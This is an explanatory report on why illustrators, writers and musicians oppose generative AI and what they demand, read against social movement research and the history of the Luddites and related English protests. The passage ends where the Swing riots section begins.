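# What earlier backlashes against technology predict about creators' resistance to AI

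## What creators object to in generative AI and what they ask for

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from very large collections of existing works. Since 2022, illustrators, novelists, actors and session musicians have organised against it through marches, strikes, lawsuits against AI companies and lobbying of legislators. In this report, creators are people who make or perform works, and rights holders are the copyright owners, often publishers, film studios or record labels. The two groups do not always want the same thing on AI.

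A backlash is organised opposition to a technology or to the terms on which companies introduce it. The best-known example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. People look to earlier backlashes partly because the AI disputes are unfinished. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported that as of 5 November 2026 US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. Most of the older movements ended long ago, so people can check what they won and then ask how closely their situation resembles the creators'.

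### How developers train a model on copied works

Training is the stage at which a model learns from copied works, before anyone uses it. The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, explains in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that developers first collect works, which means copying them. The company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator, told the Office that it had used two billion captioned pictures, and Google researchers trained a 2022 language model on over two billion documents, including four million books.

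The developers then set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense. For a language model, the training program takes a sentence, has the network predict each next token (a word or piece of one), and compares the prediction with the actual token. One of the Office's examples is a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The program adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes slightly more probable after "There are few", then does the same for every word that follows, across the whole collection. For many image models, the program instead adds random noise to a captioned picture and trains the network to predict that noise, so that it can remove it. After training, the network can start from pure noise and a caption and produce a new picture.

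Training produces a set of weights. Users have sometimes extracted near-exact film stills or news text from a model, but most output resembles the training works only in kind or style. *Musicians Take on A.I* (Elsila, 2026), an article for the New York branch of the musicians' union, describes how the software breaks a guitar riff into small units of data, absorbs it into patterns drawn from a record label's whole catalogue, and then produces music just different enough not to be a copy. A copied riff is infringement and fairly easy to track, but a new riff in the same style is usually neither.

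Generative AI can also reduce the value of the works it was trained on. Novels compete with one another, and a model trained on novels can produce more at almost no cost. The Copyright Office calls this market dilution and gives the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels taking sales from the human-written ones the AI was trained on.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for dilution in 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon by running AI-detection software over the full texts and matching the books to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample but took only 12.1% of sales in the first months after release, so on average they sold less than the other books. Their share of all sales in the sample still rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The number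 of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Both multiples need some caution because the sample contains only books published from January 2023 on, and so started almost empty. Comparing the same period around each book's release is more reliable, and on that measure books with no AI text earned less per title in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue per book rose 35%. The pattern fits dilution, but the data are observational and cannot rule out other causes.

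According to *Dream machine* (2026), Stanford researchers found that after AI images entered an online marketplace, the number of human-made images fell and customers chose the AI ones.

### Four objections

**Use without permission.** One artist told the Copyright Office that work posted online to build a career "can be stolen at any time and used without my permission". This objection does not depend on lost sales. Creators also raise it against the companies that own their work. In a joint statement published in 2026 by MMF Aotearoa, a New Zealand music managers' group, artists' and songwriters' organisations complained that major labels and publishers were writing to tell musicians that their music was already part of an AI licensing deal.

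**Lost income.** *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional artists. Generative AI had reduced the income of 54% and the earning opportunities of 90%, by their own account. Artists with strong grievances were probably more likely to answer, because recruitment was largely through artists' own networks and the survey was presented as a study of workplace effects. The paper acknowledges the risk of bias. Duke University (2025) published a projection that 24% of music creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028, a loss of €4 billion a year. The damage is unlikely to fall evenly. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) recounts that Judge Chhabria, who heard authors' claims against Meta, thought AI books would take few readers from a writer as famous as Agatha Christie but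 might prevent unknown writers from ever finding readers.

**Imitation of a voice, a face or a style.** Copyright does not protect style, so a model that can write or draw in somebody's manner may harm them without infringing copyright. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, told the Copyright Office that its members would have to compete with scripts from systems trained on their own work. Voices and faces raise a separate problem because they belong to a person rather than to a work. In their joint statement, the musicians complained that when labels asked for consent at all, they often asked only about the voice and not about feeding the music into a model.

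**Loss of craft and meaning.** Some of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues described younger colleagues giving up, and others now record themselves at work to prove that a human made the picture. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists, many of whom saw art as something a community does together and prompting a machine as its opposite. Opinion was less uniform than in the larger survey: nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. A royalty can settle a complaint about lost income and perhaps one about permission, but it does not address the objection that making art is losing its meaning.

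### Six demands

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a union of 70,000 professional musicians in the United States and Canada, sums up three of the demands as consent, credit and compensation in the slogan for its 2026 contract campaign. On its *Human Made Human Paid* campaign website, the union defines consent as no replication without authorisation and credit as naming the musicians whose work goes into training. On compensation, it says, "If AI learns, we should earn!" The union also says, "We are not here to fight technology or tools for music creation."

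The demands for consent, credit and compensation are each partly undefined. Elsila explains consent as the ability to "opt in or out", but an opt-in rule requires a musician's permission first, while an opt-out rule lets companies use the work of anyone who hasn't objected. It is hard to see how credit would work for a model trained on millions of recordings. Compensation could come from the AI company or from the label that sold it the catalogue. The union wants both to pay, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026).

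The fourth demand is disclosure of training data. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* lists "clarity and transparency" among the principles in the musicians' joint statement, along with consent and fair pay. Creators cannot refuse or charge for a use they do not know about, so the other demands are difficult to enforce without disclosure.

The fifth demand, limits on replacing people, is in tension with the third. Follett's *Stop A.I. Theft*, the AFM's petition to the labels, presents consent, compensation and credit as a way to prevent the displacement of musicians. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that payment would do so. In its mathematical model, a platform sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside output from an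 AI trained on both. If the platform pays nothing for training, the weaker creator stays only as long as her work sells, and if she leaves, the platform loses her data. It therefore keeps the price of creators' work low enough to preserve her sales. If the platform must share AI revenue with her, that income is enough to keep her. The platform then raises the price of creators' work, and her customers switch to the AI, even though it is no better or cheaper than before. Both creators earn more than they would without payment, but the weaker one no longer sells any work.

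This is theory, and it assumes that a departing creator can withdraw her data, which is realistic where training licences expire or the AI needs a steady supply of new work. Still, it shows that creators' demands to be paid and not to be replaced can conflict. A union can try to reduce this conflict by making replacement save companies less money. *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), a bulletin from the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, describes terms under which a label that releases a track with a purely synthetic voice pays streaming royalties into a common fund as though a human had sung it.

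The sixth demand is outright refusal, which many creators also practise. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 85% of respondents never used generative AI in their work. Taylor and colleagues describe fan-fiction writers who took their stories off public sites, or deliberately wrote unsuitable ones to spoil the training data. The large organised campaigns mostly ask for less. In January 2026, hundreds of American creators signed the declaration "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) reports that they wanted AI companies to seek licences, as some already did.

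### The rules in dispute

An exclusive right is a copyright owner's sole power to use a work in certain ways, such as copying or adapting it, and to let others do so. Everyone else needs permission unless a legal exception applies.

Fair use is the main exception to copyright in American law. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. The dispute over AI training is largely about that last factor. Meta argued to the Copyright Office that only harm to the particular work counts, not competition from new works of the same type. The Office disagreed but admitted that this was "uncharted territory".

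A text and data mining exception lets people copy copyrighted works for computer analysis without permission. The European Union's 2019 version covers research organisations, and also anyone else with lawful access to a work, unless its owner opts out by objecting. Creators' groups told the Copyright Office that opting out puts the burden on the wrong party and comes too late for models already trained on the work.

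A compulsory licence is a legal right to use a work without the owner's consent at a price set by law. Congress created one in 1909, when it feared a monopoly in player-piano rolls. Few people support one for AI training, because creators would lose the power to refuse and technology companies say they owe nothing. Under a collective licence, one organisation negotiates a single deal for the works of many owners and shares out the money. An extended collective licence also covers owners who never joined, unless they opt out. The Copyright Office advised letting voluntary licensing develop and trying extended collective licences where it fails.

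In collective bargaining, a union negotiates one contract with employers for all the workers covered. Workers don't need to own a copyright to benefit, which makes it valuable to session musicians whose recordings belong to a label. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) describes the dispute involving the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) as a question of whether the owner of a recording can bargain away the interests of the people who played on it. Collective bargaining can leave out independent musicians, however, and Ray's *We Need a Union*, a petition from such musicians, asks the AFM to fight for them too in its talks with the labels.

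### Five ways a backlash can end

Campaigns as different as a machine-breaking riot and a contract negotiation can be compared by what happened to the rules afterwards, and the outcomes in these cases fall into five types.

| Outcome | What counts | Which demands it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction of the technology | A government, court or employer bans the technology or limits its use | Refusal, limits on replacing people |
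| Payment or licence | The technology goes ahead, but its users owe money or need a licence | Payment; consent too, unless the licence is compulsory |
| Contract terms | A union and employers agree conditions that bind only them | Potentially all six, for covered workers |
| A law against the protesters | The state outlaws the protest or punishes it more severely | None |
| No change | The rules stay as they were | None |

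One campaign can produce several of these, sometimes years apart. They also measure rules rather than livelihoods. People can win payment and still lose their customers, as in the model by Luo and colleagues.

### The creators' own work as raw material

Creators differ from most earlier protesters in one respect that could change the odds. A generative model needs existing songs, books and pictures, whereas a power loom did not need the hand weaver's old cloth. The people the model threatens have therefore already made some of its material. This gives them a legal claim that weavers never had, and perhaps withholding power, the ability to cut off something the technology's adopters need. Elsila says musicians have this leverage because an AI company needs millions of recordings. The union wants labels to leave out any musician who has not agreed.

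The strength of that leverage varies by trade. Record labels, not musicians, own most recordings. Works already used to train a model are also hard to remove from it. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the Copyright Office that it knew of no technique for removing whole works at scale. Developers may also find other material. Researchers at Cornell trained an image model on about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse in advance, and reported results comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3% as much data. If that holds for music and fiction, a strike by the owners of old work would hurt AI companies much less than the unions hope.

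## What social movement research says about when protest changes policy

A protest group can gain an advantage by controlling something the other side needs. Since the 1970s, sociologists have looked for other advantages, mostly by comparing groups that won with groups that lost. Their evidence comes largely from the United States and from groups that wanted something from a government or an employer, so it applies more directly to creators' strikes and lobbying than to actions such as a boycott by readers.

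### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

Researchers still start from *The Strategy of Social Protest*, which the sociologist William Gamson published in 1975. Critical Mass Bulletin (2025), a newsletter for sociologists who study social movements, announced a conference to mark the book's fiftieth anniversary. Gamson was testing pluralism, the view that the American political system is open to any group that organises and makes its case. He drew a random sample of 53 "challenging groups", from trade unions to revolutionary organisations, out of the hundreds active between 1800 and 1945.

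Gamson recorded two kinds of success, and *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) quotes his definitions. Acceptance meant that a group's opponents came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". New advantages meant that the people the group spoke for gained something during the challenge or its aftermath. Gamson called it a full response when a group won both, co-optation when it won acceptance alone, preemption when it won advantages alone, and collapse when it won neither.

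Fuller (2005) reports in *What Works?* that 49% of the groups Gamson studied won most or all of the new advantages they sought. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter that shares its title with Giugni's review, reports that 58% won acceptance, new advantages or both. So about 9% won acceptance alone and 42% won neither. The real failure rate was probably higher, because Gamson relied mainly on published histories, and historians write less about groups that died out.

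Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and groups that wanted to replace their opponents did badly. Labour organisations that sought concessions from employers had some success, while early ones that wanted workers to take over the companies had none. Winners also tended to be centralised and bureaucratic. Gamson counted a group as centralised if it had a dominant leader or a central committee, and as bureaucratic if it had a written constitution, a membership list and at least three internal levels. About 43% of the groups formally split, and those groups won less often.

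Groups that used "constraints", actions that harmed the opponent's interests, also won more often than average. In Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981), *Three Perspectives on Three Books*, Gamson objected to the many readers who took this to mean that violence works. Fewer than 30% of the groups had any violent encounters. Those that fought did slightly better than average, and those that only suffered attacks all failed. Gamson thought that groups fought because they were confident and gaining ground, which would make violence partly a result of success. Nonviolent constraints had a stronger link with winning than violent ones did. Studies of strikes disagree. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) cites research in which violent strikes failed more often than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, and other research in which violence went with success in France.

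### Why small groups organise more easily

Gamson also found that groups did better if they offered selective incentives, benefits that only members can get. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson had explained why these might matter. Suppose a new rule would be worth $10 million to a trade, and a campaign to win it would cost $1 million. If the trade has five equal companies, each would gain $2 million, so any one would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If the trade has 100,000 people, each would gain $100, and no single contribution noticeably changes the chance of winning. Everyone does better by letting the others pay, so the campaign may never start.

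Olson thought large groups got round this problem by compelling people to contribute, as when a contract requires every worker to pay union dues, or by offering selective incentives such as insurance. Lobbying then becomes a by-product of an organisation that people joined for other reasons. Many sociologists find this theory too narrow, since organisers often have no such benefits to offer and people join out of solidarity or anger. Olson's theory still explains a good deal about creators. The big record labels resemble the five companies, while illustrators and session musicians resemble the 100,000 people. A musicians' union that already negotiates pay has an advantage over freelancers who must build an organisation during a dispute.

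### What the reanalyses overturned

Gamson printed the complete dataset in his book, and other researchers reanalyzed it. He had mostly used simple tables that compared one trait at a time with success, so a trait could look helpful only because it was associated with another one. For example, unions made up a large part of the sample. If unions tended both to be bureaucratic and to win, bureaucracy would look helpful even if it had no effect. One group's success may also have depended on another's, in which case the 53 groups would provide less evidence than 53 independent cases.

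In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) analyzed several traits of protest groups at once. The strongest predictor of success was not trying to replace opponents, followed by the number of allies, the absence of splits, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions. Whether a group had used violence added little to the prediction.

In 1981, John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross agreed with much of Gamson's account. They found that a group's own beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more than outside support or circumstances. But centralised, bureaucratic organisation helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. This may be because opponents find it easier to talk to a group with an identifiable leader.

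Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis was the most damaging challenge to Gamson's findings. According to Giugni's 1994 review, Goldstone found that groups won during broad national crises, and that neither organisation nor tactics affected whether or when they succeeded. Gamson replied that Goldstone had let technique obscure the theory and the historical cases, though Gamson's own results had also suggested that crises mattered. Fifty-three groups spread over 145 years are too few to settle the argument. Most of the reanalyses did confirm that groups fared badly when they tried to replace their opponents and when they split.

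### Four explanations of success

**Resource mobilisation** theory holds that grievances are common, so what separates movements is their ability to gather people, money, skills and contacts. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* summarises research by Daniel Cress and David Snow on organisations of homeless people. The successful organisations had leadership, outside advice and somewhere to meet, but they did not all have much money.

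**Political opportunity** is how open a political system is to a challenger at a given moment. In the 1960s, American farm workers were trying to unionise. The government's bracero programme let Mexican labourers into the country for short periods of farm work. Growers illegally used them to replace strikers, and nobody enforced the law. After the programme ended in 1964, strikes hurt the growers much more, and the United Farm Workers organised unions where earlier efforts had failed. Churches, civic groups and officials also helped. Herbert Kitschelt has used the same idea to compare anti-nuclear movements across countries, and Rachel Schurman has extended it to industries.

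Framing is how a movement describes a problem so that others see it as their own. Holly McCammon compared campaigns in different American states for women's right to sit on juries. The successful ones presented the problem as serious and widespread, and gave a clear rationale and concrete evidence for the change they wanted. A persuasive frame isn't always enough, however, because the same message may succeed in one year and fail in another.

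**Political mediation** is the theory that protest works through its effect on officials who already have reason to act. Amenta, Caren and colleagues set it out in a review, *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (*Annual Review of Sociology*, 2010). On this view, no tactic always works. A modest protest may be enough if the government and its officials already sympathise, but otherwise a group needs to threaten something they value, such as their seats.

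The Townsend Plan, an American movement of the 1930s, demanded $200 a month for everyone over sixty. Congress never passed the plan, but older people still gained a good deal from the movement. The legislators it endorsed significantly increased spending on old-age programmes, and its electoral work partly influenced senators' votes on an important pension bill.

Amenta and colleagues also reviewed 45 journal articles from 2001 to 2009, covering 54 movements. Fifty of the movements had at least one positive effect on policy or politics. In 47 of those, the size of the effect depended on something else, most often which party held power. These figures probably make protest look more powerful than it is, because researchers tend to study famous movements, which did better. Studies found weak or no influence in only 3 of 24 cases involving labour, black civil rights or feminism, compared with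 weak, no or negative influence in 13 of 30 others. Creators' groups are much smaller than those three movements. They also face an industry with a great deal of money at stake, one of the situations in which Amenta and colleagues say movements struggle.

### Recruiting supporters and winning

Amenta and colleagues found in their review that what helps a movement grow often does not help it win, contrary to what researchers first assumed. A movement needs many committed supporters to have much influence, but the things that attract them can hinder it later.

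The appeals that attract members can also weaken a movement's political influence. The Townsend Plan quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, largely because of its exciting promise of $200 a month. Opponents then used that figure to turn the public against the more modest pension bill the movement was sponsoring. The leaders in charge of recruitment were often at odds with the understaffed lobbyists in Washington, and the organisation couldn't present coherent testimony to Congress. Similarly, the Ku Klux Klan's division of the country into "us" and "them" in the 1920s brought in members but reduced its influence on elections.

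Creators' talk of theft may carry the same risk. The word rallies artists, and it appears in the title of the musicians' petition to the record labels. But an American judge has to apply the fair use factors, and a legislator may want to know how a licence would work. Amenta and colleagues cite research showing that, in court, arguments about rights work best. A movement can deal with this by changing its language for each audience, or by leaving lawsuits and lobbying to specialist organisations.

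Protest also has the most effect early, in getting an issue onto the political agenda. It has less influence over what a law says, whether it passes, and how officials enforce it. Those later stages can take years, and public interest may not last that long.

### How public attention rises and falls

In "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts and the people affected care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix it. They gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require some of them to give up benefits they enjoy. Interest falls as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. Attention to the problem then settles at a lower level, though usually still higher than before the cycle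 began.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, many people benefited from the arrangements behind it, and it was not exciting enough to hold an audience. The complaints about generative AI fit the first two conditions fairly well, because most people do not earn a living from art or music and many find the tools useful. Downs was generalising from a few American examples, so the cycle is a plausible pattern that may not hold in every case.

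He also observed that agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiastic phase often outlive it. A movement that gets its demand into a statute or contract while people are paying attention can therefore keep it after the news moves on, whereas sympathy alone may leave it with nothing.

### Why cause is hard to show

To prove that a movement changed a policy, a researcher has to show that the change would not have happened without it. This is difficult because, as Amenta and colleagues point out, many other actors and conditions usually influence the same decision. Public opinion, parties and interest groups may all be changing at the same time. American equal employment opportunity laws are a typical case. Paul Burstein, who studied them, concluded that social changes shifted public opinion, the civil rights and women's movements gave that opinion a definite form, and political leaders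 turned it into law. Researchers cannot remove any one of these to see what would have happened without it.

Even in apparently simple cases, it can be hard to tell whether protest changed a decision. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, an oil installation in the North Sea, and Greenpeace called for a boycott. Sales fell and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni notes that somebody else, perhaps a politician, may still have persuaded the company. Asking decision-makers doesn't help much, because officials rarely admit that protesters swayed them.

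Comparing campaigns helps somewhat more in explaining why some succeed. *The Efficacy Of Protest* follows one animal rights group in Seattle through campaigns against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and the fur trade. Tactics, organisation and political setting were similar in all four, but the results differed. The study suggests that culture and identity explain the difference. In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, Biggs and Andrews (2015) asked why some American cities desegregated their lunch counters while others resisted. They argue that protest works by threatening established interests and by winning over bystanders.

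Historians can also look for evidence of a movement's influence in documents. Amenta and colleagues suggest checking whether the movement changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes that decided it, or the way officials carried it out. The fact that a law followed a protest does not show any of these effects. Documents are usually the best evidence available for older backlashes against technology, which often involved only one campaign in one country.

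### Seven conditions to check

Four of the conditions in the table below come from movement research. *Poor People's Movements*, by Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, supports the condition of withholding power. It argues that poor people win concessions by refusing to work, pay rent or obey the law. It also argues that building large organisations uses up the energy needed for disruption, which is a reason for caution about the second condition, an organisation older than the dispute. Olson's theory supports that second condition, but Goldstone's reanalysis does not. The evidence for powerful allies is stronger, because allies matter in both Steedly and Foley's reanalysis and political mediation theory. Access at a moment of decision is a form of political opportunity that is easier to check.

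The fifth condition, a demand that adopters can meet without stopping the technology, has a basis in both social movement research and the history of technology. The groups Gamson studied did badly when they tried to replace their opponents, and a ban comes close to replacing a company whose whole business is a new machine. Historical cases include the player piano, which Congress allowed while making its users pay.

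The last two conditions come mainly from the history of technology. The outcome of disputes over new machines often depends on whether an old law covers them, and objectors with a law on their side are asking officials to apply a rule they already have. Amenta and colleagues offer some indirect support, finding that extending an existing policy takes fewer favourable circumstances than creating a major new one. The case for acting early comes mostly from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which argues that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on it and change has become expensive.

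Some of these conditions come from the history of technology, so finding them in the same historical cases is weaker evidence than finding them in new ones. The conditions also overlap. For example, a powerful ally is often the person who provides access.

| Condition | When it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding power | The objectors can stop something adopters need, such as labour or works, and adopters cannot quickly replace it | Movement research |
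| An organisation older than the dispute | The objectors had a working union, guild or society before the technology threatened them | Movement research |
| Powerful allies | Officials, companies or large organisations with their own reasons to help take the objectors' side | Movement research |
| Access at a moment of decision | The objectors can reach a legislature, court, regulator or bargaining table before it settles the rule | Movement research |
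| A demand that adopters can meet without stopping the technology | Adopters could agree to the main demand and carry on using the technology | Both |
| Existing law on the objectors' side | A law or right already in force plausibly covers the new use | Mainly the history of technology |
| Action before the public has adopted the technology | The organised campaign begins before ordinary people use the technology routinely | The history of technology |

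## Machine-breakers and petitioners in English textiles and farming, 1802 to 1832

The Luddite attacks began in 1811, after woollen workers had spent most of a decade trying to control machinery through the law. In the west of England, skilled men called shearmen finished woven cloth by hand, raising its nap (the fuzzy surface) and then cutting it level with heavy shears. Gig mills mechanised the first job and shearing frames the second. Laws from the 1550s and 1560s that were still in force banned gig mills, limited how many looms an employer could keep in one building and required workers to serve an apprenticeship.

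### The old statutes

In April 1802 two clothiers, the trade's employers, introduced gig mills at Warminster in Wiltshire. Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes what followed. Shearmen went on strike and threatened those who kept working, and arsonists set fire to clothiers' farm property. The owner of a new six-floor factory at Staverton responded by bringing in shearing frames, and armed guards kept the crowd from doing more than breaking his windows. Opponents tried and failed to have the courts treat the machines as a nuisance, but wages rose for a time in some places and many of the gig mills stopped.

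Workers also prosecuted employers under the old statutes. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP Henry Lascelles explained in 1806 that Parliament had suspended the laws to guard against these prosecutions. The first suspension, in July 1803, was meant to last a year. Gloucestershire weavers complained in a petition, also printed in Hansard, that they had let it pass because the clothiers promised a general revision of the law in the next session. No such bill appeared. Each year, the weavers said, the clothiers waited until the session was nearly over, claimed there was no time to investigate, and asked for another suspension. Some clothiers in Yorkshire, Gloucestershire and Somerset also petitioned about parts of the next extension. Hansard records that when the Lords considered it in March 1806, they stopped these clothiers' lawyer mid-argument because the bill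 merely continued an existing measure.

A Commons committee took up the question that year. Randle Jackson, a barrister, argued for the cloth-workers and shearmen in an address published in London as *The speech of Randle Jackson, Esq*. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) praised the small Yorkshire clothiers who made cloth at home with a few hired men, but called their fear of factories "wholly without foundation". It noted that the factories in and around Leeds made at most 8,000 pieces of cloth a year, while Yorkshire's output of broad cloth had risen from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805. These figures fairly described the trade in 1806, but factories replaced the home clothiers over the following decades. The committee added that even if merchants had been rushing to build factories, Parliament should not have stopped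 them, because every Briton had a birthright to use his capital as he chose.

The woollen workers had existing law on their side, which is one of the seven conditions drawn from earlier research. It helped them little, because Parliament could repeal the statutes more easily than the workers could enforce them, and it did so in 1809.

### The framework knitters' bill

The framework knitters of the East Midlands made stockings and lace on hand-worked machines called frames, which many of them rented from employers known as hosiers. In 1812 Gravenor Henson and a committee of knitters lobbied Parliament for a new law for more than five months, after other knitters had spent much of the previous year breaking frames. Their bill would have banned some cheap kinds of lace and hosiery and required employers to pay wages in money, since some paid partly in goods.

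The MPs who examined the bill at first heard almost entirely from the knitters, and became more doubtful about it after the hosiers testified. Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012) reprints their conclusions. The MPs accepted that employers made unfair deductions from pay, but doubted that laws could fix this. They recommended dropping several hosiery clauses, keeping rules for lace, and letting the Act expire early in 1815 unless Parliament renewed it.

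The Commons passed the bill a few days later. According to Hansard, the last member to speak before it passed argued that customers abroad who bought cheap lace would buy none if only the better kind were legal. He also recalled a 1664 charter that had allowed a knitters' company to search workshops and destroy bad work. The charter had gradually fallen out of use, and the Commons condemned it in 1753. The member chose not to force a vote because so few members were present, so the bill may have had less support than its success suggests.

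On 24 July the House of Lords rejected the bill in one afternoon. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reproduces the four speeches, all of them hostile. Lord Lauderdale said that under a minimum wage, employers would dismiss people when trade was slack. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, quoted the foreign advice "laisser faire" and credited machinery with Britain's lead in manufacturing. Lord Holland agreed with both. Holland and Lauderdale opposed regulating the trade but wanted milder treatment of the knitters. Holland had spoken in February against hanging frame-breakers, and Lauderdale had signed a written protest against it in March, which Hansard preserves.

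### The Luddite risings

The frame-breaking had begun in villages around Nottingham early in 1811, when trade was poor, hosiers were cutting pay and food was expensive. At Arnold, knitters first went into workshops and removed the jack-wires, without which a frame could not work, and left them in churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. When that failed, a crowd gathered in Nottingham on 11 March to complain, and that night knitters destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold.

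Griffin lists the knitters' demands as fair rates for their work, jobs for men who had served an apprenticeship, and an end to payment in goods. They also objected to hosiers using extra-wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a sheet of knitted fabric. Hosiers could also run wide frames with lower-paid women. At Bulwell on 10 November, attackers destroyed every wide frame in a hosier's house and left the standard ones untouched, although one of them died in the fighting. Later, attackers also broke standard frames where the hosier paid reduced rates or employed women. The knitters were therefore partly defending men's hold on the trade.

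Early in 1812 the attacks spread north. In Yorkshire the shearmen, known there as croppers, destroyed shearing frames around Huddersfield and Leeds until few remained in use outside the largest mills. On 12 April they attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers helped to drive them off and two Luddites died. Some of the croppers later assassinated another mill owner, William Horsfall. The Yorkshire Luddites then turned to raiding for weapons. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds that included spinners, carters and coal miners broke power looms, but the machine-breaking was so closely mixed with food riots and radical politics that historians have trouble separating them.

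The Luddites took their name from Ned Lud, who had reportedly broken stocking frames at Leicester in 1779. Letters signed by "General Ludd" gave an impression of central command, but Griffin finds only hints of one, such as a letter seized by a spy from General Ludd's "secretary" in Nottingham to a junior general in Huddersfield. Most attackers worked in local groups, often disguised, and relied on their neighbours' silence. Knitters in the town of Nottingham had a union and took legal action, but neither mattered much in the surrounding villages, where much of the breaking took place. The Luddites therefore lacked the centralised, bureaucratic organisation that Gamson later associated with winning.

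### Breaking machines to bargain

Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, disputed the idea that the Luddites were blindly attacking progress. He called much of the earlier wrecking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so strikes were hard to organise and employers could easily find replacements. Breaking the frames stopped production even when replacements were willing to work.

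An 1814 letter from Nottingham's town clerk shows how knitters' tactics depended on who owned the equipment. Knitters were striking against one firm, J. and George Ray, which mostly employed men who owned their knitting frames, so they could hurt it by refusing work. Other hosiers controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought breaking frames was probably the workers' most effective weapon against those firms. Breaking frames let renters deprive a hosier of equipment, as owners could by refusing work.

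Hobsbawm's examples from before 1800 include successes. After riots in 1726 and 1727, Parliament approved an agreement that gave western weavers much of what they wanted. Miners who burned pit machinery in Northumberland in the 1740s won a sizeable wage rise. He made only modest claims for the method, since poorly paid workers in crowded trades were usually on the defensive, and keeping wages from falling counted as success.

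The Luddites mostly did not hate technology, and it is mostly wrong to use their name as an insult for artists who object to AI. By 1811 knitters had worked on stocking frames for some 200 years, and they had broken frames in earlier disputes over apprentices and pay. Lancashire rioters in 1778 to 1780 spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted into a cottage, and destroyed larger ones that suited only factories. But the Yorkshire croppers did want shearing frames gone, because the frames did the croppers' work, and the Lancashire weavers who attacked power looms had a similar reason.

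### Troops, the Frame-Breaking Act and the trials

The government sent 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian peninsula in 1808. It also asked Parliament for harsher punishment, and the Frame-Breaking Act raised the maximum penalty for breaking a stocking or lace frame from fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. Anyone who kept another person's frame at home had to tell the owner within 24 hours if somebody damaged it, and go before a magistrate within 48 hours. The Act took effect on 20 March 1812 and was due to expire in March 1814.

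In a Lords debate reported in Hansard, Liverpool, then a minister, admitted that the main difficulty was catching anyone, but thought that fear of hanging would help. The poet Lord Byron, making his first speech there, described soldiers marching from village to village around Nottingham and arriving just in time to see the damage. He asked why men who would not betray one another under threat of transportation would do so under threat of death. Holland said that fear of the coming law had already made detection harder.

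Continued frame-breaking in March is weak evidence for Griffin's view that the Act failed, because the Act passed only on the 20th of that month. By then, the main attacks had also moved north, to shearing frames and power looms, which the Act did not cover. The courts could still use other capital offences, including murder and armed robbery. In January 1813, judges at a special court in York sentenced 17 men to hang, three of them for killing Horsfall. Organised machine-breaking in the cloth trades largely ended, although isolated attacks continued until 1816.

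### The Swing riots

Farm labourers feared the threshing machine because separating grain from straw and husks by hand earned them up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Labourers broke threshing machines in East Anglia in 1816 and 1822, and on 24 August 1830 about two dozen men destroyed one near Elham in Kent, after warning local farmers to stop using them.

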